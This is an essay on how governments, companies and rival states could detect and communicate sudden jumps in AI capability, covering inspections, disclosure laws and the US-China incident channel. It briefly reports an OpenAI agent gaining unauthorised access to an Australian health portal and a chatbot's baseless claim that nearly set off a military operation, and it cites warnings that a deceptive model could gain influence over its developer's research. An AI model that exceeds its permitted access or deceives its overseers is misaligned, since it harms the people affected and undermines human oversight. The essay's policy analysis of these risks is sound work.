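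Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A large training run occupies thousands of them for weeks, which distinguishes it from most other work. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would describe the run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to check that the description matched the snapshots. This would require tamper-proof chips and inspectors who could keep the developer's secrets.

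Better software leaves much less evidence. A new algorithm may come from one person's idea and a few small experiments, and a researcher can remember it and take it to another country. Better algorithms also undermine limits on hardware. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer that stays under a fixed limit on computation can train a model that would have needed about 12 times the limit at the start. To keep capability constant, the limit would have to fall by about 70% a year, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Capability thresholds like Amodei's avoid this problem, but inspectors can test only the models they know about.

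Automated research adds another difficulty, because AI systems that design new algorithms run on the same chips as systems that answer customers' questions. A company could switch a data centre from one use to the other without building anything. Outside evaluators with access to the company might notice the switch, but a state running a secret project would not give them access.

Inspections also need to be better when progress is faster. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden project. If the project's capability doubles every month, it becomes eight times as capable in three months, and inspectors have a 27% chance of finding it by then. If capability doubles every four months, the same gain takes a year, and their chance rises to 72%.

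## How clear communication could lower the risk, and when it could raise it

Inspectors can spend months searching for facts that a developer's own staff already know. If the staff told the right people, a jump in capability would surprise fewer of those people. But they need different information, and some need it much sooner than others.

| Who would have to know | What they need to learn | From whom | How early |
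|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own government | What the best unreleased model can do, and how much it speeds up research | The company, outside evaluators, whistleblowers | Before staff use the model widely |
| Operators of hospitals, banks and power grids | Which attacks have become possible | The company or a cybersecurity agency | Weeks or months before release |
| Rival governments | Whether a hidden project is about to overtake them, and whether a strange event was an accident | The other government, or their own spies | Years for bargaining, hours for an accident |
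| Investors and other companies | That AI research capacity is becoming more valuable | Published measurements | Years |

Published measurements may be enough for investors. The other groups need information that companies and governments usually keep secret.

### Models in use before outsiders know of them

Companies use new models themselves before they sell them, a practice called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues warn that while nobody outside is watching, a model that deceives its developers could gain influence over the company's research. They also warn that the company could secretly use its models to speed up that research until no government could check its power.

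The gap between internal use and public knowledge varies. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it seven months later. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public first heard of the model in late March, through a draft announcement that Anthropic had left unsecured. Anthropic officially announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. OpenAI gave some warning before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of OpenAI's cyber scale, and it paused some of the work its staff were already doing with the model. It began the release on 3 September.

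Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. If capability doubles every four months, a developer's best system improves by about a quarter in six weeks. If it doubles every month, the system becomes 2.6 times as capable, and if it doubles every ten days, 18 times. The same delay could therefore conceal a much larger gain in capability during an intelligence explosion than it does today.

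A gap before release can also protect people. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. A rule that forced companies to release models sooner would have taken away that time. A better rule, which Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball suggested in 2024, would require companies to disclose when a model in development reaches certain capabilities, whether or not they plan to release it.

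### What companies disclose

Many companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. They report a model's test results in a document called a system card or model card, usually on the day of release. Outsiders can learn from the card which dangers the company has tested for and how close the model came to the thresholds, but by then the staff may have been using the model for months. Some cards come out after release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later.

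Reporting only whether a threshold has been crossed can also hide progress toward it. A company that promises to act when AI doubles the speed of its research can truthfully report that it is below the threshold at 1.1 times the old speed and again at 1.9 times.

Test results may also understate what a model can do. According to *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), this is because reasoning models can do many tasks only if they have enough computing power to think them through. Readers can learn little from a card that reports results at one level of computing power about what the developer could achieve by devoting a whole data centre to a problem.

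Reports on how much of its research a company has automated come closer to what a government needs to know. But companies choose their own measures, so nobody can compare Anthropic's figure for the work Claude "led" with a competitor's.

Evaluators with access to a company can check such claims. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and found an acceleration that its staff had not expected, and the public learned of it within the same year. This is the best evidence so far that access can prevent a surprise. But Anthropic invited the evaluators and decided what to redact, and a company that wanted to hide a breakthrough could refuse to let them in.

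Employees can warn outsiders even when their employer does not want them to. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that could cost them their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

California now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the state's AI law. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Both protections are poorly suited to a sudden jump in capability, because a company that discovers a much better training method has broken no law, and an engineer who reports the discovery may have trouble showing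 that it endangers anyone.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require or encourage the developers of the most advanced models to report incidents:

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Time allowed for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in danger |
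| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the underlying AI Act since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default, although a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. If capability doubled every month, a model could become eight times as capable between two summaries. The law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so Californian officials could learn of a risk while investors, other countries and the public remained unaware.

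An EU rule applies even earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, so in principle officials hear about a model before it exists. But leading models passed that threshold years ago, so officials now learn little from a notice about whether a model is unusual. They would learn nothing from it about a better algorithm that needed less computation.

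These laws mostly concern harm. Under SB 53, an incident generally has to involve death, injury, a realised catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A sudden rise in capability is none of these, so a company could make a very large jump without having an incident to report.

### A delay of ten weeks or more

A government can learn of even a definite AI incident months after it happens. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, which VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes as a health data portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

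Based on these dates, between 72 and 101 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government. OpenAI itself did not know for at least 32 of those days. After it found out, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government.

A faster reporting rule would have removed only part of the delay, because the time allowed usually runs from discovery. A 72-hour limit would have saved at least a week, but a 15-day limit might have saved nothing, since OpenAI would have met it if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August. OpenAI would have needed to notice sooner what its own agents had done to remove the rest of the delay.

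None of the three sets of rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia, whose portal it was, so Australia had to rely on the company's judgement. If nobody was hurt, the event probably fell outside SB 53, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU's code covers serious infringements of people's rights, which might include the exposure of health records, but OpenAI would have sent that report to the EU.

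If capability doubled every month, a system would become 5 to 10 times as capable in the time this news took to arrive. A company can also more easily put off deciding that a gradual improvement in an unreleased model is worth reporting, because the improvement, unlike the access, has no specific date or identifiable victim.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to continue a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents their two statements side by side. The wording is nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

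A false alarm earlier in the year may have helped bring about the channel. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four sources, about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found that the claim had no basis, and had the operation stopped. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the trade talks at which the two governments discussed AI, but neither government has linked the incident to the talks.

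China and the United States have held at least one session of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first took place during the September trade talks. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the next session. By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from that session.

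The channel itself seems less advanced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also have to settle who decides whether an incident is serious enough for an alert. According to 虎嗅网, China does not want the United States to decide this alone.

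The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An event like the one in Australia would qualify under Triolo's description but perhaps not under Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system that required its companies to report. Without one, officials would have no warning to pass on.

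An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would help much less with a capability jump, because a model that doubled the speed of research might cause no accident. The dialogue could help more. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would at least let each government understand the other's results, though he doesn't mention sharing results.

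A government can also cut off communication, as China did in August 2022 when it suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen the hotline but have used it little. The same report describes a new crisis-communication working group of defence officials, which first met on 2 and 3 November 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The hotline's history supports them, because if one side suspends a hotline to show its anger, the hotline is least likely to work during a crisis, when both sides most need it.

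It may be easier to agree on reporting than on how fast to develop AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the calls by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. But one of them, Gong Ke, proposed mandatory incident reports like those in aviation, and another, Xue Lan, said that AI had already begun to improve itself.

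### Talk of a race

Some kinds of communication could make dominance or disaster more likely. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody is racing. If people believe that the winner will take everything, they become less willing to talk to competitors and more willing to neglect safety, so the description can become true. Askell and colleagues similarly caution that treating companies as interested only in profit, as they do to simplify their analysis, can be self-fulfilling.

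The American "missile gap" had this effect. In the late 1950s, politicians and some intelligence estimates warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In 1961, satellite photographs led American analysts to cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Better information corrected the bad missile estimates, but such a correction may come too late to change the plans people made on the basis of the error. It is therefore safer to publish measurements of an AI lead before talk of a race has shaped policy. Governments will talk about races whether or not companies publish anything, and a measured lead of two months is harder to exaggerate than a rumour.

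### Openness that helps rivals

Openness can also leave less time for precautions, as Bostrom warned in 2017. If a developer is four months ahead and its publications help rivals halve the gap, it has two months for precautions instead of four.

Publishing what a system can do, while keeping the method secret, can warn governments but can also help rivals. A government preparing its defences needs to know that a model can break into hospital networks, but not how the developer trained it. Yet even a bare result shows rivals that a line of research works. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar results on many tests, and published its method. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so OpenAI's announcement does not necessarily explain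 how quickly it followed. Still, a company that had doubted the approach would have had good reason to try it after seeing OpenAI's scores.

Developers can limit this drawback by sharing different levels of detail with different audiences. They could give details to their own government and to evaluators, warn the operators of vulnerable systems about particular attacks, and publish only broad measures of capability. This would not satisfy rival governments, which would still wonder what the developers had told their own government. Reassuring those rivals may require giving up some secrecy.

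Closer competition is also less of a drawback to people who fear one actor's dominance more than an accident, so whether openness is worth it depends partly on which of the two seems more likely.

### Knowing how far rivals have got

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager show with a formal model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, that knowledge of a rival's progress can make states take more risks. For example, when two competitors learn that they are level, each knows that a small cut in safety might decide the race. Before, each thought it might be so far ahead or behind that the cut wouldn't matter.

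Sharing information about AI capability can lower or raise the risk, depending on what it reveals. Armstrong and colleagues model a race between two equally skilled and completely hostile teams. In their model, publishing both teams' capabilities makes the race safer in the quarter of cases where the leader is far ahead and more dangerous in the rest. Askell and colleagues also note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large. But news of a large lead can still frighten the follower, and a state that expects to be overtaken may consider a preventive attack.

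This is a strong argument against publishing a monthly ranking of secret projects. It is a much weaker argument against informing a regulator, or an evaluator that serves several companies, because either could act on the information without giving it to competitors. Secrecy is also risky, because developers that know nothing about one another may assume the worst. Anyone relying on it to keep rivals calm must be confident that they won't learn the news from spies, whose reports may be late and lack context.

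### False alarms and hype

A company that claims to be near a breakthrough may attract investors, staff and government contracts, even if the claim proves wrong. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Officials who have heard several exaggerated warnings may ignore an accurate one.

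Even an honest warning system would produce many false alarms if jumps are rare. Nuño Sempere put the chance of a big jump in AI at 2% a year, if AI is a technology that makes such jumps at all. Suppose a test detects 90% of jumps and wrongly reports a jump in 10% of the years without one. When the test reports a jump, the chance that one has happened is only about 16%. If a second test with the same accuracy agrees, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the chance rises to 62%.

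A warning can justify a precaution even if it isn't fully trusted. At 16%, a precaution is worth taking if its downside is less than about a sixth of the loss it would prevent. Sending evaluators to the company or asking banks to install overdue repairs would probably qualify. A missile strike or the seizure of a company would not, unless the alternative was catastrophic. The analyst who reread the report on the Chinese ship was in effect applying the second test, but the forces had already moved.

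Companies can also make their claims more credible by stating them where exaggeration is punished. Securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors, so a statement in a filing, such as Anthropic's in November, deserves more trust than a remark on social media, and still more if an outside evaluator has seen the data. But penalties for exaggeration can lead lawyers to advise silence, so a rule against false claims works best alongside a duty to disclose.

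### Turning a warning into action

A government may know that a jump is coming and still do nothing useful. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, one of whom said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Several wanted to work with AI companies to build a common understanding quickly. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought that the effect of AI on armed forces would depend mainly on how well those forces absorbed it. Pruet and colleagues add that better reports would not be enough, so officials also need places to try the technology safely.

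Large institutions may also need more time than any warning gives them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that, from 2030, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them first went to sea, detection would have reached a level that, at the old pace, it would have reached fifty years after that submarine was due to retire. A navy that learned of this in 2030 could not redesign its fleet in a few months, so it could respond quickly only if it already had other designs or other ways of protecting its deterrent.

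The Manhattan Project shows how work can continue after a main reason for it has gone. Fear of a German atomic bomb was one of the main reasons for starting it. In November 1944, captured papers convinced American scientific intelligence officers that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everybody else carried on. Nobody had decided in advance what to do if the German threat turned out not to exist, and by then the project was well under way and had a new use in the war against Japan.

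Preparing for one threat can help with another. When American agencies urged a rapid move to new encryption in December 2026, engineers could consider three replacements that the US standards institute had published in August 2024 to protect data against future quantum computers. It was unclear whether these would resist whatever AI had discovered, but organisations that had started replacing their encryption had at least listed which systems used the old kind, which the others would have to do first.

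A commitment made beforehand works best if it settles what people would otherwise argue about in an emergency. It should specify the measurement that triggers it, who declares that the trigger has been met, what happens next, and when that ends. Anthropic's threshold of doubled research speed had a measurement, but the company itself decided when it had been reached, and its judgement changed within months. In a stronger version, an outside evaluator would make the declaration, which would start a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed. The period would end when the evaluator had reported to the government or, at the latest, after a fixed time. Without that limit, slow officials could stop a company's work indefinitely, so companies would resist making the commitment.

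Governments have to make promises too. If a company expects officials to confiscate its best model as soon as they hear of it, or to leak its methods to a competitor, it has a reason to tell them as late as possible. A government could encourage early disclosure by promising to protect trade secrets and by saying which discoveries would lead it to intervene. Although it cannot credibly promise never to take control of a system that could overthrow it, the government can promise that small disclosures will bring only small consequences. That promise would keep information coming during the long period when it is most useful.

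An alert sent on a Friday evening doesn't protect a hospital or power grid if nobody reads it. Operators need named contacts, money for repairs, and permission to shut systems down without a meeting.

The most useful commitment between rival states may be to delay retaliation. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI agreement could add that neither side would retaliate for a suspected AI attack until technical staff from both had spoken, with the delay limited to hours. No government would keep that promise while missiles were in the air, but one might keep it after a strange failure in a power grid, where acting on a mistake would do more harm than a short delay.

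American and Chinese leaders have so far left much of this unwritten. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone had defined which decisions humans must make. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could write such scenarios now and rehearse them with the people who would take the calls in a crisis.
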